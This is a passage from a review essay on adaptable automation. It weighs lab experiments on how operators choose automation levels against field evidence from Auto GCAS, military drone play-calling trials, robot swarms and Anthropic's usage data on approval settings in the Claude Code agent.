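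On performance, her claim fits Kidwell's result for detecting changes and, less directly, Chen's, but Park's result goes against it. On workload, the claim is harder to defend as a general rule, because the operators who chose the level in Bailey's and Kidwell's experiments reported more workload. Sauer's and Chen's results do support her, but both experiments compared the adaptable version with an adaptive one whose trigger seems to have worked badly. A designer whose adaptive system burdens its operators has good reason to consider letting them choose the level instead. The evidence for doing so is much weaker if the trigger works.

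## How operators choose levels, and what they say they want

Adaptable automation can relieve operators only if they choose levels well. They can find a level that suits them and keep it, which takes one good decision that they can make during training. Or they can change level whenever the work gets harder or the automation gets less reliable, which takes a good decision each time, often when they are busiest. The argument for adaptable automation as a remedy for peaks in demand depends on operators making these changes well.

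### A favourite level

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017), from Sauer and Chavaillaz's process-control research, pools five experiments with 154 participants. The participants ran a computer simulation of a complex workplace and could choose among up to six levels of automation. The analysis covers which levels they preferred, how often they switched, and whether either was related to performance. About 95 percent of the operators clearly preferred one level.

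The figure suggests that people given six levels don't move freely among all of them, although an operator who switches for every serious fault and then switches back would also have a favourite. Part of the benefit of adaptable automation may therefore come from letting each person settle on a suitable level, rather than from varying the level over time. That could also explain why Sauer's adaptable version did better than a low or medium fixed level in 2013.

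Staying at one level can be the right choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator diagnoses 80 percent of faults correctly by hand and the automation diagnoses 90 percent correctly. The operator does better by delegating, even if the automation drops to 85 percent. If it drops to 70 percent, continuing to delegate means ten fewer correct diagnoses per hundred faults. An operator who diagnoses 95 percent correctly by hand does better not to delegate in any of these cases.

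Two operators can both be right to stay at different levels of automation, because the point at which switching becomes worthwhile can differ between them. Operators choose well if they switch when conditions cross their own break-even point, so the number of switches is a poor measure of how well they choose. To switch at the right time, they need a fair idea of their own accuracy and the machine's, and they have to notice when either changes.

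### Fitting the level to the person

If people differ in the level of automation that suits them, a designer might be able to predict each person's level. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, using attentional control, the ability to focus, ignore distractions and shift between tasks. They gave 303 students a questionnaire that scores this ability from 20 to 80, and asked how much of a target-spotting job each student would hand to a computer that was right 90 percent of the time.

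Students in the lowest quarter for attentional control wanted the computer to do 67.5 percent of the job on average, compared with 61.5 percent for those in the highest quarter. The difference was statistically significant but small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the low group would want more help than one from the high group about 59 percent of the time.

Thropp's team then had 18 students from each group do such a job. Lines flashed on a screen and tones sounded in earphones, and the targets were the short lines and short tones. Students handled the lines, the tones or both at once, and could switch between four levels as often as they liked.

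| Level | Who identifies the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | The student, with no help |
| 2 | The student, who then sees or hears the computer's answer and can change their own |
| 3 | Level 2 for one side of the screen or one ear, level 4 for the other |
| 4 | The computer, unless the student vetoes its answer within three seconds |

Students hardly used level 3, possibly because working out a strategy for a split job took too much effort. They divided their time fairly evenly among the other three levels. Those with low attentional control spent 44 percent of their time at level 4 and 14 percent at level 1, while those with high attentional control spent 29 percent at level 4 and 30 percent at level 1. Thropp and colleagues had predicted this pattern, and they describe attentional control as inversely proportional to the preferred level, although the overall test for a difference between the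 groups was not significant.

In a second experiment, 32 other students from the same pool did the same tasks at a fixed level, either 2 or 4. The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how well someone tells targets from non-targets, with zero meaning guessing. Students with a fixed level averaged 2.84 for tones and 1.37 for lines, while those who had been free to choose averaged 2.16 and 1.14. Thropp and colleagues concluded that people did better without the choice, and suggested that attending to the options took effort or that students didn't recognise when they needed help.

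That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the students were not randomly assigned to the two experiments. Also, the first experiment's averages combine answers from before and after the computer's help, while the second's include only the final, aided answers. Since the help improved accuracy, this difference alone would give the fixed levels higher scores.

The experiments themselves provide better evidence of poor choices. A computer that is right on 90 percent of targets and 90 percent of non-targets has a sensitivity of about 2.56. A student at level 4 who never vetoed the computer would have matched that score, but the students fixed at level 4 averaged 2.27, so their vetoes seem to have lowered their scores. In the first experiment, students were told to pick whichever level would help them perform best. They still spent about a fifth of their time at level 1, although they were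 far less accurate than the computer on the lines.

The one benefit of choice was that students with low attentional control had the most even balance between false alarms and misses when they could pick their level. Without that choice, they became more cautious about lines than about tones.

### Fitting the choice to the moment

Thropp's students did sensibly choose more help when they had more to do. They spent 41 percent of their time at level 4, which gave the most help, when they had both tasks and 30 percent when they had one. Even with both tasks, they spent most of their time at levels that gave less help.

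A larger pair of experiments examines this kind of choice more closely, although people chose the automation's transparency (how much of its reasoning it shows) rather than its level. The automation gave the same advice and had the same authority throughout. The results are still relevant because people also had to decide, case by case, whether extra help was worth the effort of using it.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had 73 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. An aid recommended one and was right 80 percent of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The full display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores, so a student could notice, for example, that the calculation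 left out the rain. In 100 missions the researchers set the display, and in the other 50 the students chose it after a six-second preview.

Students chose the full display on 39 percent of missions. They tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder, which averaged 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty against 3.9 for the rest. The stakes made no significant difference. The screen labelled each mission high or low risk, and mistakes on high-risk missions cost more of a cash bonus, yet students chose the full display on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones.

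When the aid was right, students accepted its advice 88 percent of the time with the basic display, 92 percent with the full one and 91 percent when they chose which to use. Compared with the basic display, that is one or two more accepted out of the 40 correct recommendations in a set of 50 missions. Choosing the display did not make students better at rejecting wrong advice, and their overall ability to tell good advice from bad did not differ significantly between the three conditions. They rated their workload higher after the missions in which they chose, even though there were half as many of those missions.

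Tatasciore and colleagues had reason to suspect their design, because the full display had improved accuracy in their earlier studies but not in this one, and choosing between two equally good options can't help. They therefore ran a second experiment with 88 other students, without the preview and with the two fixed displays in separate blocks. Students started each mission in the choice block with the basic display and could click for the full one, which they did on 43 percent of missions. They were again no more accurate than with either fixed display. They trusted the aid more than with the fixed basic display, and this time having the choice did not significantly raise their workload.

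Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 students never asked for the full display and 16 always did, so about three in ten made the same choice every time. Participants in the process-control simulation similarly favoured particular levels.

When the team combined these results with those of its four earlier experiments, people used the aid more accurately, made correct decisions faster and had a lower workload with the full display than with the basic one. The gain came from accepting more good advice rather than catching more bad advice. For this task, leaving the full display on works at least as well as letting people choose. However, the researchers had deliberately removed any clutter or delay that would discourage people from asking for a fuller display, and a real control station might have less room for it.

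We can't conclude that students asked for the full display too rarely. They requested it mostly on hard missions, so their results with and without it are not comparable, and a student who skips it on an easy mission may lose nothing. Tatasciore and colleagues avoid that conclusion for the same reason. In an earlier study they describe, people requested more explanation on 68 percent of trials and decided faster than people who had to step through all the information, with similar accuracy.

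### What experienced operators ask for

Students with an hour's practice may not know what they need, so it also helps to ask people who do the job. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, worked through a series of designs with experienced military drone operators. The operators did realistic tasks in a simulated control room, commented on them, and came back after the researchers had changed the design.

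In the first study, five reservists with four to seven years of experience monitored the condition of five drones. Each drone's readings were on a separate screen page, and the operators compared them with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and tracing the source of a fault took about 13. The operators complained of high workload and could not imagine supervising a sixth drone.

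The researchers then marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, and put all the drones on one screen. Checking a drone now took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. These times stayed the same when the researchers doubled the fleet to ten. Later versions had up to 20 drones, and Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could efficiently supervise about 15 with moderate automation, but could control the missions and cameras of only three.

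The operators were probably right that a sixth drone was too much for them with a paper checklist, but the limit came from the interface rather than from the operators themselves. The same five people used every version, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But practice alone is unlikely to have cut the checking time by more than half, and the job had also changed from reading numbers to looking for coloured marks.

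Experienced users can also want more choice than a designer has provided. Calhoun and colleagues developed FLEX-IT, which lets a pilot supervising several drones move between four modes, from manual control to plays. According to Porat and colleagues, the evaluation was promising, but users also wanted to use several modes within a single task. For example, a pilot might call a play to search an area but steer one leg of the route by hand. Playbook's designers had aimed at something similar by letting operators add waypoints to a play.

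The same wish for mixtures came up in naval work. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, presents interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. With task delegation, the software proposes ranked tasks and the human picks one. With goal delegation, the human sets goals, and the software chooses tasks, starts them and reports back. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that began calmly and ended with an acute threat. Neither clearly preferred one for every situation.

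The researchers therefore combined the two, and two more experts evaluated the combined pattern. In it, the software collects and filters sensor data largely on its own and offers an interpretation with its reasons, while the operator can still inspect the unfiltered picture. The software then ranks possible actions, and the operator can add others. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats apart, but needs the operator's approval for actions that could escalate a conflict. The experts again preferred different levels of automation for different stages of a decision, depending on the circumstances.

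This fits the four-stage model but conflicts with the Air Force experiments, in which mixed levels slowed work on linked tasks. The findings may be compatible, because the Air Force researchers imposed the mixtures, while FLEX-IT users wanted to make their own and the naval designers tied the levels to how dangerous an action was. A split made for a reason may be easier to remember than one that assigns half the targets to a computer because they appear on the right. Still, the opinions of four experts cannot show that a mixture is free of mode errors, and van Tuijn and colleagues list confusion about who is in control as a disadvantage.

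Operators' views of the naval pattern could also depend on what happens when they don't respond, a detail that an evaluation may not bring out. Van Tuijn and colleagues call the cautious setting "human-approved execution", but in their more detailed design the software acts either when the human approves or when a visible countdown runs out. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that is a veto (level 6), not consent (level 5). An officer who likes the idea of approving every dangerous action might object to a system that treats silence as approval during an attack. Operators can lock critical tasks to this setting before a mission, but the software still acts when the countdown ends. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully evaluated the pattern's claimed advantages.

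### Why preference is not performance

Evidence of this kind helps show whether operators would accept a system, whether it fits the way they work and what habits they would bring to it. A few experts can spot a missing function or an order of steps that nobody follows on a real ship, and one such objection may justify a redesign. The number of participants matters much more for estimating how often operators will make mistakes or how much faster they will be.

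An operator's refusal to use an option is also informative. Kirlik argues that leaving an aid switched off can be rational, and the operator may know of a drawback that the experimenter did not measure. Satisfaction may also matter in its own right, particularly to people who will do the job for years. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) ran two online studies of how adaptable automation affects people's sense of autonomy and competence, their satisfaction and their view of their own role.

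These findings don't show whether people perform better with what they prefer. The software-menu experiment and Sauer's 2012 study both suggested that people can feel more efficient or more confident with what they control than their results justify. Thropp and colleagues warned engineers that the amount of control operators want may not be the amount they need.

The gap could arise because people feel the effort of a task directly but can only estimate their accuracy. The students in Tatasciore's experiments responded to difficulty, which they could sense, but not to risk, which they had to read off a label and reason about. Operators may therefore judge fairly well when a job is tiring but poorly when an error would be serious.

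### Training, defaults and suggestions

Defenders of adaptable automation can reply that these are the choices of beginners, and that choosing is a skill. The experiments don't rule this out. Thropp's students had two minutes of practice with each task at each level. Tatasciore's participants were still getting faster and more accurate in their last block of missions, the first in which the full display had a clear advantage over the basic one. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that experts might use a choice differently.

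However, the same students received feedback after every mission on whether they and the aid had been right, which is more than most operators get at work. They became better at the task, but the option to choose still did not make them more accurate than a fixed display. More practice of the same kind might not be enough. Training would probably have to include the choice itself, for example by showing trainees how they did at each level under light and heavy load, so that they learn at what load switching levels helps them.

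If most people have a favourite level and some never change a setting, the starting level may matter more than the range of levels available. In Tatasciore's second experiment, the basic display was the default, and 24 percent of students never asked for more. In the first, students had to pick a display each time, and 16 percent always picked the basic one. The experiments differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that people tend to keep the default.

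A designer could also set the default for each person. The weak link between attentional control and preferred level suggests that a questionnaire would be a poor basis for this and that records of the person's own performance would be better. Porat and colleagues cite Wilson and Russell's finding that tailoring automation to the individual had more potential benefit than basing it on group averages. But a good default only fits the level to the person. If that level is high and the automation becomes less reliable, people who never change settings will be exposed to its errors.

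Suggestions from the system address the other problem, changing level at the right moment. Tatasciore and colleagues propose displaying a measure of each mission's difficulty, perhaps adjusted to how well that person had done on similar missions by hand. A wrong suggestion would do less harm than a wrong change of level. But this makes the design a hybrid, and like adaptive triggers, it needs a signal that is right often enough for operators to keep paying attention to it.

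More information might not change people's choices. Tatasciore's students could already recognise the harder missions, and they largely ignored a red label that marked the risky ones. A system that recommends a setting and explains why might do better than one that only displays a fact. The operator would still need time to answer, which is one reason Thropp and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be better for the system to act first.

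## Evidence from flight tests, exercises and everyday use

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls of an F-16, without waiting for a command, when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground and the pilot has not pulled up. The US Air Force has used it in everyday service since late 2014. Pilots very rarely come this close to the ground by accident, so only years of ordinary flying, not laboratory studies, can provide enough cases to judge how well it works.

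Trials outside the laboratory expose a design to real vehicles, weather and radio links. Most lack a comparison condition, so they can show that a design is workable but not that it is better than an alternative. The reports also come mainly from organisations that built or paid for the system, which have more reason to publicise successes than failures.

| System | Who could start a change of level | Type |
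|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The computer, when a crash is imminent | Adaptive |
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | The computer, from its estimate of the crew's intentions; the crew could override it | Hybrid |
| US Army delegation-control flights | The operator, by calling plays | Adaptable |
| Allied IMPACT | The operator, by calling plays, with advice from software | Adaptable |
| OFFSET robot swarm | The commander, by calling plays | Adaptable |
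| Claude Code, a software agent | The user, by changing what needs approval; the agent can also stop and ask | Hybrid |

### Taking control and handing it back

The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, says the software uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check the aircraft's projected path, and starts a recovery at the last instant. Asia Times reports that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft reaches a safe altitude. The recovery is triggered by an event rather than by the pilot's condition. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or absorbed in a target, but the software does not need to determine which, because the aircraft needs to climb in every case.

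Starting the recovery late also weakens one objection to Inagaki's case for machine authority, that a pilot who ignores a warning may have good reason to. In the earlier invented example, pilots left 45 real warnings and 80 false ones unanswered, so only 36 percent of the unanswered warnings were real. If the computer waits until the last moment at which it can still pull up, most of the false warnings should have cleared. If 76 of the 80 clear and all 45 real ones remain, 45 of the remaining 49, or 92 percent, are real. However, a late recovery leaves little margin, so an error in the map or the aircraft's position does more harm.

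According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had received six different warning systems before Auto GCAS, but its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings could not help a pilot who was unable to respond, and they often sounded too early for other pilots, who became annoyed and ignored them or switched them off. The development team concluded that a successful system would have to be "nuisance free" and able to take control. Field evidence rarely includes a before-and-after comparison like this one, though it covers only the warnings and not Auto GCAS.

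Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Earlier reports gave lower counts, with four pilots in Air & Space Forces Magazine and later 11 pilots and ten aircraft in Popular Science, which cited a company spokesperson. Thuloweit's Air Force account, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes one of these pilots, a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high g-force and survived after the system acted.

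A save like this is easier to credit to the system than most benefits of variable automation, because the aircraft was heading for the ground and an unconscious pilot could not have changed that. The credit is less certain when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. Interpreting a count of saves also requires knowing the hours flown and the number of crashes that happened despite the system. Popular Science notes that a member of the Air Force's Thunderbirds display team died in training in 2018 as a result of losing consciousness under g-force, so such accidents did not end when Auto GCAS entered service.

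There is less evidence from the F-35. The laboratory says the Air Force fielded the system on that aircraft in 2019. Asia Times reported no saves on the F-35A at a time when 92 percent of the Air Force's and Air National Guard's F-35As had the software. Because saves are so rare, a short period without one is weak evidence for or against the system.

Nuisance activations of Auto GCAS are harder to assess than saves. Edwards Air Force Base reports that test crews carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in 2010, and that engineers later adjusted the trajectory predictions, altitude buffers, recoveries and pilot interface, partly to "decrease nuisance potential". The tests show that the aircraft can recover itself repeatedly, but because the test pilots dived at the ground on purpose, they do not show how often the system would interrupt a pilot who is knowingly flying low. Weighing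 the saves against such interruptions requires the number of unwanted recoveries per thousand flying hours, which cannot be inferred from the engineering changes. The squadron that tested Auto GCAS was still testing fixes for problems found in the field after the system entered service.

The 2010 tests also covered a pilot-activated recovery system, the adaptable counterpart of Auto GCAS, in which the pilot starts the automated recovery by hand. It suits a disoriented pilot who realises that something is wrong, but it can't help one who is unconscious or has not noticed the danger. The two systems cover different failures, so an aircraft can usefully carry both.

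Financial claims for the system deserve more caution than the saves. According to Air Combat Command, a safety analyst named Mapes calculated that each dollar spent on it would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. That was a forecast by an advocate seeking approval. The Air Force has kept the system. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians in New Mexico servicing its components on 31 March 2026.

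### Acting on what the crew seems to intend

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, from the 1990s, acted on a much vaguer signal. Its Cockpit Information Manager estimated what a helicopter's crew was trying to do and rearranged the cockpit to suit. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* lists the behaviours that pilots could perceive: choosing which page a display showed, selecting symbols, removing clutter, placing windows, panning and zooming, and allocating tasks. One wrong estimate of intent could therefore have several visible effects at once.

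The evidence on automatic changes to helicopter displays consists of workload measures and pilots' judgements from the simulated missions described earlier. There is no clear test of whether the computer was right to change a display page, as there is when it acts in a near-collision with the ground, and nobody can count how often a well-placed window prevented the loss of a helicopter.

The Army intended the programme to end in flight, and Kupferer's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate From Concept to Flight Demonstration* gives Boeing's account of how it developed. A flight demonstration can show that the software keeps up with real sensors and a real crew, but showing that estimating intent was worthwhile requires the same crews to fly comparable missions without it too.

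Most of what outsiders know about the Associate comes from its builders. Miller, Hannen and Guerlain, who wrote *The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Cockpit Information Manager*, all worked for Honeywell or Boeing, and they subtitled the paper "acceptable behavior from a new crew member". The builders reported some faults, but they also chose the missions, the measures and what to publish.

*Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System* (2016) describes later Army tests of a modified Black Hawk with "pilot-selectable" autonomy. The automation could find a route between obstacles, identify safe landing areas and avoid threats, while the pilot could select a landing point, redirect the aircraft at any time or share the controls. The cockpit showed what the automation was doing and would do next. The design is adaptable in the sense used here, despite the word "adaptive" in its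 name, because the pilot selects the autonomy.

### Plays in the air

The delegation experiments with uncrewed aircraft took place in simulators, but the Army also tried plays with real vehicles. Slides from NASA describe two demonstrations. At Fort Ord in California on 23 April 2009, one operator used Playbook-style control in an urban combat scenario with a real Yamaha RMAX uncrewed helicopter, a real ground robot from Carnegie Mellon University and two simulated drones. The operator could also give commands by voice. During the scenario, the helicopter and the ground robot had to coordinate the delivery of a load slung beneath the helicopter.

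The second demonstration took place on 19 May 2011 at Fort Hunter Liggett, also in California. The Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate and Boeing flew the RMAX and a Boeing ScanEagle drone with two simulated aircraft. The plays covered route reconnaissance, convoy support and help for troops under fire. In NASA's example of a play for troops under fire, the single call "Tango" sends one drone to watch over the troops and look for ways out, a second to provide a wider view, and an uncrewed helicopter to drop medical supplies.

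The slides list reduced workload and high situation awareness among the features of the 2009 demonstration, but they give no measurements to support this, and the demonstration's stated goal was an initial proof of concept. For 2011, they list collecting performance and workload data as a purpose. *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration* (Shively and Sadler, 2020) repeated the claim in the same words to an audience interested in civil drones. The flights are good evidence that one operator's call could set real air and ground vehicles working together, but the workload claim has much weaker support than its repetition might suggest.

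Shively and Sadler also report the views of ten licensed drone pilots who had talked through a set of imagined problems with a fleet. The pilots' estimates of the largest number of aircraft that one person could normally manage ranged from five to 20, with an average of 12.8. They generally favoured high automation with the option to take control of a vehicle, though two wanted full automation in all conditions. Because the pilots had just considered the same problems, the fourfold spread in their estimates suggests that they were picturing different amounts of help from the automation.

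### Autonomous Warrior 2018

In November 2018, Australia hosted a much larger trial at Jervis Bay, New South Wales. *The future of unmanned operations demonstrated at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2018), an official release from the Defence Science and Technology Group, called it the largest activity of its kind ever conducted by western allies. One part tested Allied IMPACT (AIM), a version of the US Air Force's play-calling station extended by scientists from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. According to Australian Defence Magazine, the appeal was that one operator could control several vehicles.

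*Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that AIM combined 22 components from 14 organisations. Besides the plays, it had software that pointed out areas where a threat was likely, and an animated narrator that gave briefings and explained recommendations on request. A single operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles, of which 11 were simulated and six were real, including aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Simulated vehicles add to the operator's decisions but break down or lose contact only when programmed to, so managing 17 real vehicles would probably be harder.

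The programme ran six live trials and seven simulated ones. In the live trials, an operator who already knew AIM well dealt with smuggling, the protection of a military unit and an attack on a base, while seven military experts from four of the countries watched and rated the system. In the simulated trials, each an hour long with 35 tasks, the experts operated the system themselves. The simulated trials are better evidence of usability, because experts who have used a system can say more about its faults than experts who have watched a practised operator. The live trials are better evidence of whether the equipment works.

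| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the mission completed | Over 92% on average |
| Time to respond to an intruder | 100.5 s on average |
| Time to answer a commander's question | 69 s on average |
| Accuracy of those answers | Over 95% |
| Workload | Acceptable, with some lower-value tasks dropped |
| Experts who saw "great value" in the concept | 6 of 7 |
| Experts who thought it could reduce staffing | 6 of 7 |
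| Experts who thought it could shorten response times | 7 of 7 |

If the completion figure counts the 35 tasks of the simulated trials, the operator left up to about three undone in an hour, which fits the remark about dropped tasks. Dropping minor tasks under pressure may be the right decision, but it also keeps the workload rating down, so "acceptable" workload and high completion both depend on which tasks the scenario designers classed as minor.

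All seven experts thought that AIM could shorten response times, but a time of 100.5 seconds can't confirm this without a comparison in which the same experts met the same intruders using an ordinary control station. Their judgement about staffing lacks such a comparison too. Situation awareness was rated "high", but the operators' knowledge was not tested. Trust varied between the experts, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to the system's immaturity or to the experts' understanding of it. This explanation may be right, but it doesn't account for an expert who understood AIM well and still distrusted it.

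The presentation came from the programme's own scientists, and its title describes achievements. It does report the dropped tasks and quote one expert who said operators would need more use to build proficiency and trust. The more serious problem is that the demonstration, which more than 100 scientists prepared for, was meant to show military customers what the technology could do, so nobody had much reason to look for the conditions in which the plays failed.

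### One commander and a hundred robots

The US programme OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), funded by DARPA, tested larger groups of robots in a series of field exercises, in which teams took mixed swarms of small ground robots and drones to Army urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's swarm commander during the last exercise and concluded that a single person can deploy 100 robots of different kinds on real-world missions.

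In Oregon State University's account, Julie Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. The robots handled their own movement, and the account does not describe the software choosing plays for the commander. This is adaptable automation in which one command directs many vehicles.

The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise the researchers also used physiological sensors, and an algorithm estimated overall workload from five components. A continuous estimate catches short peaks that the ratings miss, but its usefulness depends on how well the algorithm's threshold represents real overload.

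Adams and colleagues report that the estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold but that the commander still completed the missions. The magazine IEEE Spectrum, describing a later paper from the same research, says the controllers were overloaded only 3 percent of the time in a particularly challenging multiday urban experiment. Both can be true, because the first concerns how often the estimate crossed the threshold and the second how long it stayed above it. In a two-hour mission, 3 percent is 3.6 minutes, which could be 22 crossings of about ten seconds each. Whether that is reassuring depends on when the crossings occur, and a commander is most likely to be overloaded when the mission is going wrong.

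The researchers used the estimate to analyse the exercise, not to control the robots. If it had triggered an adaptive system, the automation would have intervened often, even though the commander was completing the missions without it. Some interventions might have helped, but others would have been the brief, badly timed switches that make physiological triggers hard to use.

The term "one person" also needs a definition. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which settled on five human roles after five large exercises. Its swarm commander set the objectives and the plan but did not command the swarm directly. A separate swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, and the other roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and support staff. That team's experience does not refute the finding of Adams and colleagues, whose commander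 worked differently, but it shows that a swarm can need far more people to keep it running than to give it orders. A claim about staffing has to count all of them.

### Pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with a crewed fighter and take tasks from its pilot. The pilot's position is harder than the OFFSET commander's, because the pilot also has to fly an aircraft and possibly evade an enemy. The magazine Seapower reports a demonstration of some of the groundwork, in which General Atomics directed its jet-powered MQ-20 Avenger drone from a rugged tablet aboard a modified King Air, a small propeller aircraft. The operator could assign the drone complex behaviours instead of steering it, which resembles calling a play.

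Defense Advancement's *US DoD Flight Test Demonstrates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capabilities* (2022) describes a test by BAE Systems and a Pentagon office in which a crewed fighter and several uncrewed aircraft carried out a combat mission with real sensors. This test is closer to the intended use.

Both reports describe the success of a technology that its maker hopes to sell. They show that the data links and the tasking software can work in the air. However, a fighter pilot often cannot look at a tablet for as long as the task needs, as an operator in a King Air can. The workload evidence that matters for fighters would come from pilots who had to fly, fight and delegate at once, ideally compared with crews of two flying the same missions.

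### Software agents in everyday use

The largest body of everyday data on people setting a machine's level of autonomy comes from coding rather than aviation or robotics. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, a coding agent built on the company's language model, Claude. An agent here is a program that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files and running code. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, as at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users can also turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, though they can still interrupt it.

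People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

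The two trends suggest that experienced users had not simply stopped watching, as complacency theory might predict they would. But more interruptions need not mean closer attention. A user who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who has switched approvals off can only interrupt, so the same vigilance would produce more interruptions with approvals off.

Selection may explain part of the rise in auto-approval. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least about five a day. These users may have been more willing than most to delegate work from the start, and people who disliked the tool may have stopped using it sooner.

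The rise also doesn't show that individuals adjust the setting to suit each task. The average would climb by the same 20 points if a fifth of users turned approvals off permanently at some point and the rest changed nothing. Anthropic says part of the trend may reflect people configuring the product to their taste, which would match the process-control experiments, where nearly every operator had a favourite level.

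Human involvement also appears to be less common on complex tasks. Among requests that other companies' software sends to Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

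The agent can also reduce its own autonomy by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its stops increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and also to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent) or to get approval before acting (11 percent). Of the users' interruptions, 32 percent were to supply technical context the agent lacked or to correct it. Miller's argument that no instruction covers everything seems to apply to coding as much as to drones.

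In this kind of hybrid, the system only initiates changes that reduce its own autonomy, so it avoids the worry raised by adaptive systems in cockpits and control rooms, that a machine will take over work unasked. A needless question usually causes a delay at worst, though the delay can be serious if the user has walked away thinking the agent was working.

Anthropic sells the product it studied, and only it can see the underlying records. The data come mostly from software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake. Claude classified the tasks and reasons, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Checking that would require comparing sessions in which the agent asked with similar ones in which it had to go ahead without an answer.
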